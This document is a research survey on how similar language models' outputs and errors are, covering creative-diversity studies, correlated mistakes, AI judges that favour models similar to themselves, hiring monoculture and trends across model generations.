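Small changes in a prompt's wording made little difference to the answers. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, and 42 models answered every version. Answers to an original prompt and to its paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for answers to the same wording.

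Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and training on other models' outputs may make the models so alike, but their experiment does not establish the cause. They also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. If reward models favour one of several equally good answers, preference optimization could turn that small preference into a large one. But any two sets of scores will correlate less once the clearly good and clearly bad answers are removed, so the lower agreement is weak evidence of a flaw in the reward models.

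### How similar different ideas look

The 0.8 figure sounds high because Jiang and colleagues compared it only with pairs of answers to different prompts, which do not share a topic and score between 0.1 and 0.2.

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline based on answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. They used the original answers from 43 of the models, which Jiang's team had shared with them, and sorted the answers by idea in two ways. A clustering program grouped the embeddings of answers to 50 prompts, and Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer to one idea. The two methods gave the median similarities of about 0.70 to 0.72 mentioned earlier.

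Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% exceeded the 0.8 threshold when Claude sorted the answers and 32% did when the clustering program sorted them. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of all pairs of answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 under min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs from one model therefore pass the threshold about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than a comparison with unrelated prompts implies.

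The stricter baseline also has a weakness, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. It is based entirely on answers from language models. If models write in a shared style when they discuss the same topic, that style makes even their different ideas score as more similar, and the baseline is too high. Human answers to the same prompts would show whether this happens, but neither study has them.

The same correction changes how to interpret the finding that the 50 most similar answers came from eight models. If the 25 models were completely interchangeable, 50 random answers would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to the one model expected if the models were entirely separate. Nobody knows how many people would contribute to the 50 most similar answers if 25 different people were tested instead.

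The scores between models look a little more hopeful against the stricter baseline. Two answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B or Qwen2.5 72B have an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 if the same model wrote both, and roughly 0.75 to 0.81 if two different models did. Switching models brings the similarity much closer to the level for different ideas, although some of the drop could come from each developer's house style, which embeddings alone cannot separate from ideas. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI models' legal judgements, describes the original finding as even stronger similarity between models than within them, which is the reverse of what the pairwise scores show for these large models.

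### The river and its long tail

Readers can check the time metaphor more directly by noting what each answer compares time to. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The plot became the best-known illustration of their claim.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the two clusters were mostly an artifact of plotting the answers in two dimensions, which captured less than a fifth of the variation in the 43 models' answers. When Claude labelled the answers one by one, 90.2% contained a comparison to a river. The next most common comparisons were to a thief (4.5%) and to weaving (3.3%). The answers contained 144 different comparisons in all, most of them rare. One model that kept answering with lists of metaphors supplied over a third of all mentions, and without it the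 number of different comparisons drops to 78.

In their own experiment with 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% of answers contained a river. The original paper was therefore wrong about the second cluster, but its broader point about this prompt holds up, because one image dominates both sets of answers. A person who switches between these models will usually get the river again.

Much of the tail in the newer set comes from models that offered several metaphors in one answer, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such answers. Without those answers, the effective number was below two even for the whole pool.

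Time is an extreme case because it was the least varied of 12 topics when Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much individual models repeated themselves. Across all 12, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers that Claude could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.34. That number is still low for 15 models, but the models come from only three developers, and a fifth of the answers did not fit any one idea.

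### Asking for something less obvious

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training, partly because the sampling method min-p had not solved it. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p's failure is weak evidence against other remedies, especially since the min-p researchers' own human ratings showed no clear gain in diversity. Users can also ask for a less obvious answer.

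They tested five ways of doing so on the 15 newer models and all 12 topics. One prompt asked for an original metaphor that avoids clichés. Another told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach. The most effective prompt began by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

All five increased the spread of the embeddings on average. The poet prompt mainly widened the range of each model's own answers and did much less to move the models apart. It raised effective rank, a measure that roughly counts the independent directions in which a set of answers varies, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers together. (Part of the difference between the within-model and pooled figures comes from the number of answers, since 50 answers can't vary in more than 49 directions.) For the models'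 average answers, effective rank rose only from 6.5 to 8.1, and another measure of the differences between models showed no gain.

There is also less evidence of new ideas than of new wording. When Claude sorted the answers by idea, the effective number rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a change that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude could classify, but the share it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these unclassified answers may contain unusual ideas and others may be muddled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra variety would be useful to a writer.

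*IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar limit when it tested prompts meant to break habitual thinking, asking models from several providers for inventive solutions. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a whole remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

### Twenty-two models and 102 people

A pool of models may give repetitive answers and still be as varied as a group of people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared 22 models with 102 paid volunteers on three standard tests of creative thinking. The first is to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a hammer. The second is to start from a given word, such as "candle", and write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next that comes to mind. The third is to name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

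The answers to these tests are short and have a fixed format, so shared habits of phrasing are less likely to make the models look alike than they would be in stories or essays.

For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept one model from each of seven developers, so that several versions of Llama or GPT would not exaggerate the similarity between models. They combined each respondent's answers to a question into one text, embedded it and measured the distance to every other respondent's text. The table gives the average distances, and a higher number means more variety.

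| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers varied less than people's on every test, even though individual answers were about as original. On the uses test, average originality was 0.711 for the models and 0.696 for people.

Format still explains part of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett compared only the one-word uses, the averages were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. That gap is about half the size of the one in the table, but it is large for answers with almost no room for style.

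Paid participants sometimes use chatbots to answer for them. If any did so here, the human answers would look too uniform. The researchers removed 12 suspicious participants and checked the rest against older answers that other researchers had collected in person, mostly before chatbots were common. The older answers were somewhat more varied on one test and somewhat less varied on the other two, so chatbot use probably did not distort the comparison much.

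Using models from different developers added almost no variety. In a separate test with ten objects, five versions of Llama had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers. Wenger and Kenett read the full distribution of scores as showing slightly less variety within the Llama family. With so few models, the test was unlikely to detect a modest difference, but its results make it unlikely that an extra developer adds nearly as much variety as an extra person.

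Creative instructions increased the models' variety more than Wenger and Kenett suggest when they call the effect slight. On the uses test, an instruction to be bold and original, with the promise of $200 for the best score, raised variety from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about 40% of the gap with people. An instruction to give bland and soulless answers also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the benefit may come from replacing the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, regardless of the new instruction's content.

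### Stories by models and by Reddit users

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared whole stories by ten models with stories people posted on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, a forum where one user suggests a premise and others write to it. The study used 44 premises, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words that had at least 100 upvotes. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the second writer had little chance to react to the first. Every model also wrote two stories for each premise.

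Thennal D K and Hatzel measured how similar stories were rather than how creative. They showed people three stories at a time and asked which of two was closer to the third in plot and themes. Two annotators judged each of 100 such sets and agreed 86% of the time, which is good for a question about literature.

When the reference story came from a model and the candidates came from a person and a different model, the annotators chose the other model's story as more similar to it 91% of the time. Stories by different models therefore resemble each other more than they resemble a person's. Stories by the same model are even more alike. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference and the other from a different model, the annotators chose the same model's story 89% of the time. A reader who switches models will get a somewhat different story, but probably one closer to the first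 model's than a person's would be.

More surprisingly, when the reference story was by a person and the candidates were by another person and a model, the annotators chose the model's story 73% of the time. This figure rests on only 11 sets, but an automatic method that covered all ten models found a similar one, 69%. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest this happens because models write something like an average story. Such a story can resemble each person's work, just as the centre of a town is closer to most houses than the houses are to one another, but a collection of such stories has little of the variety that people produce.

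They also had the models in a group take turns writing stories. Each model saw all the group's earlier stories and was told to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less like its own earlier ones, but the models' stories remained much more similar to each other than to people's. This is a harder test than the prompts that Schaeffer and colleagues used, and the result is more discouraging, although the ratings came from a small automatic judge that agreed with people 77% of the time.

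Part of the human advantage may exist because each Reddit story has a different author, with a different life and reading habits, while every model received much the same plain request. But this is still the relevant comparison if people who once wrote their own stories start asking a chatbot for them.

Similar results appear when models read text instead of writing it. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models from different families largely agree on which parts of a text are important, but that their choices only weakly match those of human readers.

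### Open and closed models

None of these studies was designed to compare open-weight models with closed ones. Three contain data that allow a rough comparison, and none of the three suggests that open-weight models as a group supply the missing variety.

Jiang and colleagues label every model as open or closed and report the average similarity of each pair, but they do not average the two groups separately. The table below gives those separate averages for six large models from six developers: the closed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B.

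| Models in the pair | Pairs | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed | 3 | 0.73 | 0.71–0.75 |
| One open, one closed | 9 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Both open | 3 | 0.78 | 0.77–0.80 |

Pairs of open-weight models are the most similar, pairs of closed models are the least, and mixed pairs fall in between. If open-weight models formed a separate source of ideas, the mixed pairs would be the least similar. GPT-4o is closer to all three open models than to either of the other closed models. Gemini is the least similar to the others, but leaving it out does not change the order. Six models are too few to establish that open models are generally more alike, and all six date from 2024, but the scores are clear enough to rule out a large divide between the two groups.

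Some open-weight models, mainly the very small ones, did differ from the others. Answers from the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model had a similarity of only 0.65 to GPT-4o's. But its answers were no more similar to one another, so the model seems more erratic than distinctive. Jiang and colleagues did not rate the quality of these answers. In *NoveltyBench*, much of the extra variety from a very small model was of low quality.

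Schaeffer and colleagues' two sets of time metaphors also happen to separate open models from closed ones. The 43 models from the original study were all open-weight, and the 15 they tested themselves were all closed. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the open models' answers and 80.5% of the closed models'. In samples of equal size, the paper's clustering methods also found fewer groups among the open models' answers. The closed models were mostly newer, though, and answered a slightly different prompt ("about time" instead of "involving time"), so the gap may have nothing to do with openness. Still, the open models, which came from many developers, used the river metaphor at least as consistently as the closed models, which came from three companies.

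Thennal D K and Hatzel separated their models into groups. One group held Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Another held open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters from Google, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-5 judged whether a person's story or a model's was closer to a reference story, and the study kept only its most confident decisions. When a model had written the reference story, GPT-5 almost never found the person's story closer in either group. When a person had written it, GPT-5 found the other human story closer only 7% of the time in the first group, 22% in the second, and 50% for 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3.

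The smaller open models' stories were thus less like people's, but still very like one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel attribute the pattern to scale and post-training. This explanation fits the design better than openness does, because the first group's models are much larger. The paper also lists Kimi K2.5 as closed, although its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights. Apart from the small Olmo 3 models, Kimi repeated itself the least. The automatic method judged a second Kimi story closer to the Kimi reference than the other candidate 74% of the time, compared with 80% to 90% for almost all the other large models. A large open-weight model can therefore be somewhat more varied than its closed rivals, but Kimi's stories were still far more like other models' stories than like people's.

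## Do different models make different mistakes?

When a question has a right answer, variety among models is useful because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose nine models each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right. If they err independently, a majority vote is right 90% of the time, because the vote is wrong only when at least five models are wrong on the same question. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time, no better than a single model.

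### How many voters ten models are worth

Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Statisticians describe such a group by the number of independent voters whose average would be equally reliable. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of one model's score and ρ the correlation between two models' scores, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the variance of the average of n scores contains n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv, so it equals

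v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent voters numbering m would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with an error correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. Adding more hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Error correlation | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
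| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

(This is a different quantity from the effective number of answers, which comes from entropy.)

The formula measures how much evidence a group's agreement contains, but it does not determine how accurate a majority vote will be. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows this with voters who sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise answer independently. If they copy half the time, and each answer is 70% likely to be right either way, the correlation is 0.5, so even a huge group is worth only two independent voters. Yet the group's majority vote is right about 85% of the time, because it is right 70% of the time when they copy and almost always when they don't.

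### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's covered 349 open models, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models, many of them closed. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

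On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42% and the random rate about 13%. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the two models.

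A regression estimated how much each factor added to agreement between two models. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added more than 13. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points, a shared base architecture 8, and the same increase in accuracy 5. So the more accurate models shared more errors even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

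The random rate is too low a benchmark, though, because good exam questions include a tempting wrong answer. If one wrong option attracts 70% of those who err and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated test-takers will pick the same wrong option on 0.7² + 2 × 0.15², or about 54%, of the questions they both miss. That is not far below the 60% on HELM. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating a separate chance rate for each question from other models' wrong answers.

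### AI judges

Developers often have one model grade another's answers, and shared errors distort the grades. When Kim's team used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers were marked right when they matched the judge's. The grades also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the judge got wrong.

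Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because two models are both good. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions would by chance both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer 1.3% of the time, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42.

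Nine open-weight judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did clearly better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Sharing a model's mistakes is enough to raise its marks, so a judge doesn't need the kind of preference found in the researchers' comparison, recruiters who favor candidates like themselves.

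### Do better models share more errors?

Goel's team also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and more steeply for instruction-tuned models. If the trend continues, models will become worse at catching each other's mistakes as people come to rely on them for it.

Mislabelled questions could produce some of this trend. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 3% of yes-or-no questions, and two models independently find the true answer 95% of the time. Each will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.33, because when the key is wrong, both usually give the true answer and are marked wrong. For two models that find the true answer only 65% of the time, the same bad labels produce a correlation of about 0.01. The better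 the models, the larger the share of their apparent errors that come from mistakes in the key. This is a reason to distrust the exact size of the correlation among the best models, though it doesn't make the finding false.

### One algorithm, many employers

Shared errors do a different kind of harm when each model makes its own decision about the same person. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decisions rely on the same or very similar models, and researchers have studied its effects mainly in hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine firms that take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate. Each firm can use a common algorithm or its own, less accurate ranking. If they all choose the algorithm, they can end up with weaker hires, even though it is more accurate. When the algorithm ranks a strong candidate too low, every firm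 passes that person over, whereas with separate rankings some firm might notice the candidate's strength.

If every employer uses the same algorithm, one error can shut an applicant out everywhere. Kim's team simulated this with 20 models that rated 60 résumés for the same job description, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If all firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get none. With 20 different models, about 20% got none, roughly as many as if five or six firms had chosen at random. Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion but left a good deal, though some of that was surely deserved because some résumés were a poor fit.

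The simulation's results were different when each firm had one job to fill. A single shared model was worst for firms, as the theory predicts. But firms did best with the latest model from each of five companies, even though a random mix was less correlated, so accuracy mattered more than variety in this case. The applicants who got jobs did best under the single model because it gave the same favoured people several offers to choose from. Applying widely also helped less under the single model, where sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely under random choice.

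*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether exclusion from interviews is the right measure, since an interview is often of little use to someone who doesn't get the job. This is a fair objection to the 20% figure. When the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture mostly changes who gets them. Monoculture is still a serious concern when the shared algorithm marks someone down for a bad reason, such as a health condition, and every employer repeats the error.

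### Why exclusion can be rare when shared errors are common

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, reached a less worrying conclusion. They tested 50 models, from open ones with a billion parameters to leading commercial systems, on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. The models behaved similarly, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt alone also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

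This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Kim's headline figure describes pairs of models, while a person is excluded only if every model fails them. With 50 models, a single exception is enough to prevent exclusion. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows how much such unanimous failures depend on the task. All 67 of its models missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or about 5%. On the multiple-choice science test GPQA, there were practically no questions that all of them missed. With only a few options per question, at least one of 67 models is likely to pick the right one by luck.

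Another difference is what counts as suspicious agreement. Suppose every model gets 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones right, half the questions are hard, and the models err independently on each question. Their errors will still have an overall correlation of 0.30 because they all do worse on the hard half. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and on HELM some of it became slightly negative.

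Jo's team does not conclude that the models are independent. They count a question as difficult if many of the models got it wrong, so if the models are alike, a weakness they share will make the questions it affects look hard. When the team analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the correlation vanished after adjusting for difficulty. It came back as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of the questions can explain away any agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, some correlation survived the adjustment, and the models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at.

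The cause of the shared errors hardly matters to anyone who wants to use a vote. In the example with easy and hard questions, nine models voting together are right 69% of the time, slightly less often than one model alone, even though only the difficulty of the questions links their errors. Adjusting for difficulty helps show whether the models are unusually alike, but it should not make anyone more confident in their consensus.

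### Newer models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoids the circular definition of difficulty by basing difficulty on human labels. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 human annotators had already labelled each item. The nine models came from seven families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B.

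The average error correlation between the nine models was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. How much the human annotators disagreed on an item explained only 7% of this shortfall, or 14% when the items were divided more finely. The human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges by the same formula. However, the human majority's answer was treated as correct, so if the models merely use the word "contradiction" more loosely than people do, that counts as a shared error. Overuse of that label accounted for half of the wrong answers on items that all nine models missed.

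In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer closed models alongside small open-weight ones from 2024. Each model had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
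| The same three and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The result fits the earlier finding that more accurate models share more errors. Closed models from different companies were as correlated as Gemini models were with each other, while the correlation between a closed model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. At first sight, this suggests that open models can supply independent judgement.

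But the open models were also far less accurate, and inaccurate judges can look independent simply because they make different errors. By the same formula, adding a coin toss to the three closed judges would raise their worth from 1.4 to 2.2. Adding the five open models to the six closed ones improved the vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but some of that gain may come from avoiding ties, which the study counted as wrong and which are possible with six judges but not with eleven. The three best closed models did better on their own. On 300 pairs about safety, where the closed models were not much more accurate than the open ones, the full group had the best vote, at 71.3%, compared with 69.0% for the open models and 68.0% for the three closed ones. The gain is only a few pairs, but it appeared where one would expect mixing to work. A much better test would use an open model as accurate as the closed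 ones.

Post-training may not be why strong models' errors are correlated. When Hossain and colleagues trained three of the small models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that can narrow the range of a model's correct answers, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This was light training on small models, so the result doesn't rule out that the much heavier post-training of commercial models makes their errors more correlated.

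The fact that two models come from different families is weak evidence that their errors are independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model shared more errors with a large Qwen model than a smaller Qwen did. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 by the measures least affected by extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest. Including closely related models can still make a group's combined answers worse. *Hidden Clones* (2026) pooled 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family. The best model was sometimes right but outvoted, which the paper attributes to errors shared by related models.

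Models' errors are most correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the human range comes from older research on other questions.

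### Variety that a vote throws away

Models that share most of their errors can still get different questions right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Lucky guesses account for part of that figure, but probably not all of it, and voting cannot recover a correct answer when more models choose the same wrong one.

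*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that many common measures of variety among models partly track the models' accuracy, which complicates choosing models for a vote. After controlling for accuracy, the paper still found that groups of three models gained less from voting when they failed together more often, though this link nearly vanished in a pool of models from Chinese developers.

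Pooling models works better when a correct answer counts even if only one model finds it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, compares how many of a set of known issues each model found. GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, found 555 (77.4%), and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found about 370 (51.5%). Six open-weight models together found 526, about 40% more than GLM-5.3 alone, so they did not all miss the same issues. They still found fewer than GPT-6 Astra. The gain from pooling depends on being able to confirm an issue that only one model reports, because in a vote the other five would overrule it.

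## What happens to diversity as models multiply

Most of the comparisons so far look at models at a single moment. Since 2023 the number of language models has grown enormously, and many of the new ones have open weights. Answers from different developers' models should have become less similar over those years if more models bring more variety, but more similar if developers mostly learn from the same data and from each other's models.

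### Answers from 2023 to 2026

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. About half had open weights. Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts from Jiang and colleagues' study and listed original uses for ten everyday objects, a task Wenger and Kenett also used.

The models came out in 27 different months. The researchers divided these months, in order, into nine groups of three and compared only models from different providers within the same group, so no 2023 model was compared with a 2026 one. On the uses task, the average cosine distance between providers fell from about 0.50 in the first group to below 0.40 in the last. On Infinity-Chat, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

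Some providers release far more models than others. To keep the prolific ones from dominating, Patel's team picked one model per provider at random in each group, fitted a trend line, and repeated this 1,000 times. The line sloped downwards every time on both tasks.

This check shows that it hardly matters which model represents a provider. But there are still few early models, so each early pair strongly influences the slope. The providers also change from group to group, so some of the decline could reflect which providers were in the market at the time.

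The Infinity-Chat decline is also small, with the fitted line dropping by only about 0.013 over the whole period, most clearly from 2025 onwards. The drop on the uses task is much larger, but it is based on ten objects, and Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list as a single text. If newer models write longer lists, the lists will overlap more for that reason alone. The researchers leave the effect of length to future work.

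They also suggest that models are becoming less creative, which goes beyond what they measured. Each model could be more original than its predecessors and still produce output similar to that of other current models.

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, found a similar decline among 32 models from six families, using 10,000 prompts. The decline appeared with four encoders and several definitions of distance, including one that compares only how each model's answers are arranged relative to one another, without matching answers by prompt.

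Their result is weaker evidence about open-ended questions, because the prompts came from public benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. As models improve at mathematics, their answers should become more alike because more of them are correct. The trend also includes GPT-2, from 2019, which makes the decline steeper because its average distance from the other models was 88.5, on a scale where the closest pair scored 6.8.

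Qiao and colleagues also compared each model with models from other families, regardless of date. At least 27 of the 32 models date from 2024 or later, so recent models were compared with many more contemporaries than old ones were. This could make a recent model look closer to the rest even if recent models were not converging.

### What embeddings miss

Both studies rely on embeddings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well embedding similarity matches people's judgments of similarity. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers to Infinity-Chat prompts on a scale from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical), with three people rating each pair. A day later, they scored the same pairs separately for meaning and for form (layout, sentence structure and tone).

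People's overall impressions depended mostly on meaning and partly on form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero.

A sentence-by-sentence comparison came closer to people's judgements of meaning, with a correlation of 0.61. For every sentence in one answer, it finds the most similar sentence in the other. The average of these best matches is P for the first answer's sentences and R for the second's, and the final score is

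2PR / (P + R)

This is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. If a long answer covers everything in a short one and adds ten more points, all of the short answer's sentences have good matches but many of the long answer's do not, which lowers the score. The method uses the same encoder as the whole-answer comparison, so the encoder cannot explain the different result.

One pair of answers shows how much a whole-answer embedding can miss. Both described a linear graph, a set of points joined in a line, and their embedding similarity was 0.85. The first answer correctly said that the two end points have one connection each. The second said that every point has two, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. The raters gave the pair an average of 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

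The advantage of matching sentences is uncertain, though, because with only 90 pairs, the 95% ranges for the two correlations overlap (0.22 to 0.59 and 0.46 to 0.72). Raters also disagreed about meaning, and two raters' scores had an average correlation of only 0.45. The embeddings therefore correlated with the average rating about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other.

### Fifteen open models in three generations

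Qiu and colleagues then tracked 15 open-weight models, taking one release for each year from 2024 to 2026 in five families: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute's OLMo, IBM's Granite, and GLM. They collected at least 30 usable answers from every model to each of 279 Infinity-Chat prompts and analyzed them with 25 measures covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style.

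Individual models became more repetitive. The distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them, but the distance between different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them. The table shows some of the changes between models.

| What the measure compares | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | −10.0% |
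| Best-matching sentences | +9.6% |
| Longest shared sequence of words | +3.2% |
| Short shared phrases | +1.2% |
| Whether the answer uses lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Range of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Whether it ends with a stock closing, such as an offer of more help | +169.0% |

The count of 14 out of 21 makes the growth in variety look more useful than it is, because only the first four rows concern content. A difference in whether models end with an offer of help is no use to someone who wants a new idea. Three of the four content distances rose, but two of those three rose very little.

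The 9.6% rise in sentence-level distance is the best evidence that the content itself became more varied, but part of the rise may come from differences in answer length. The gap in length between models' answers grew by almost a third, and a long answer is likely to contain sentences with no counterpart in a short one.

Qiu's team resampled the prompts in its significance tests, so the tests show that a change holds across prompts for these 15 models, but not that it would hold for other families. Five families provide only ten pairs per year, and some families changed size or architecture between releases. The finding that models repeat themselves more is easier to believe than the finding that they have grown apart, because it appears in all five groups of measures and nearly four fifths of the significant changes point the same way.

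### How repetition can look like convergence

Greater repetition within models could also explain part of the decline in embedding distance between them. Picture one model's answers to a prompt as a cloud of points, and another model's answers as a second cloud. The distance between a random point in one and a random point in the other depends on how far apart the centres are and on how widely each cloud spreads. For cosine distance, the two parts add up exactly:

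distance between models = average distance within the models + separation of their centres

Here the separation is half the squared distance between the two models' average vectors, after scaling each answer's vector to length one.

Qiu and colleagues measured 18 models, the 15 open ones and three accessed through their developers' services. The average embedding distance was 0.176 between outputs from different models and 0.101 between outputs from the same model, a difference of 0.075. Variation within each model therefore accounted for more than half of the distance between models.

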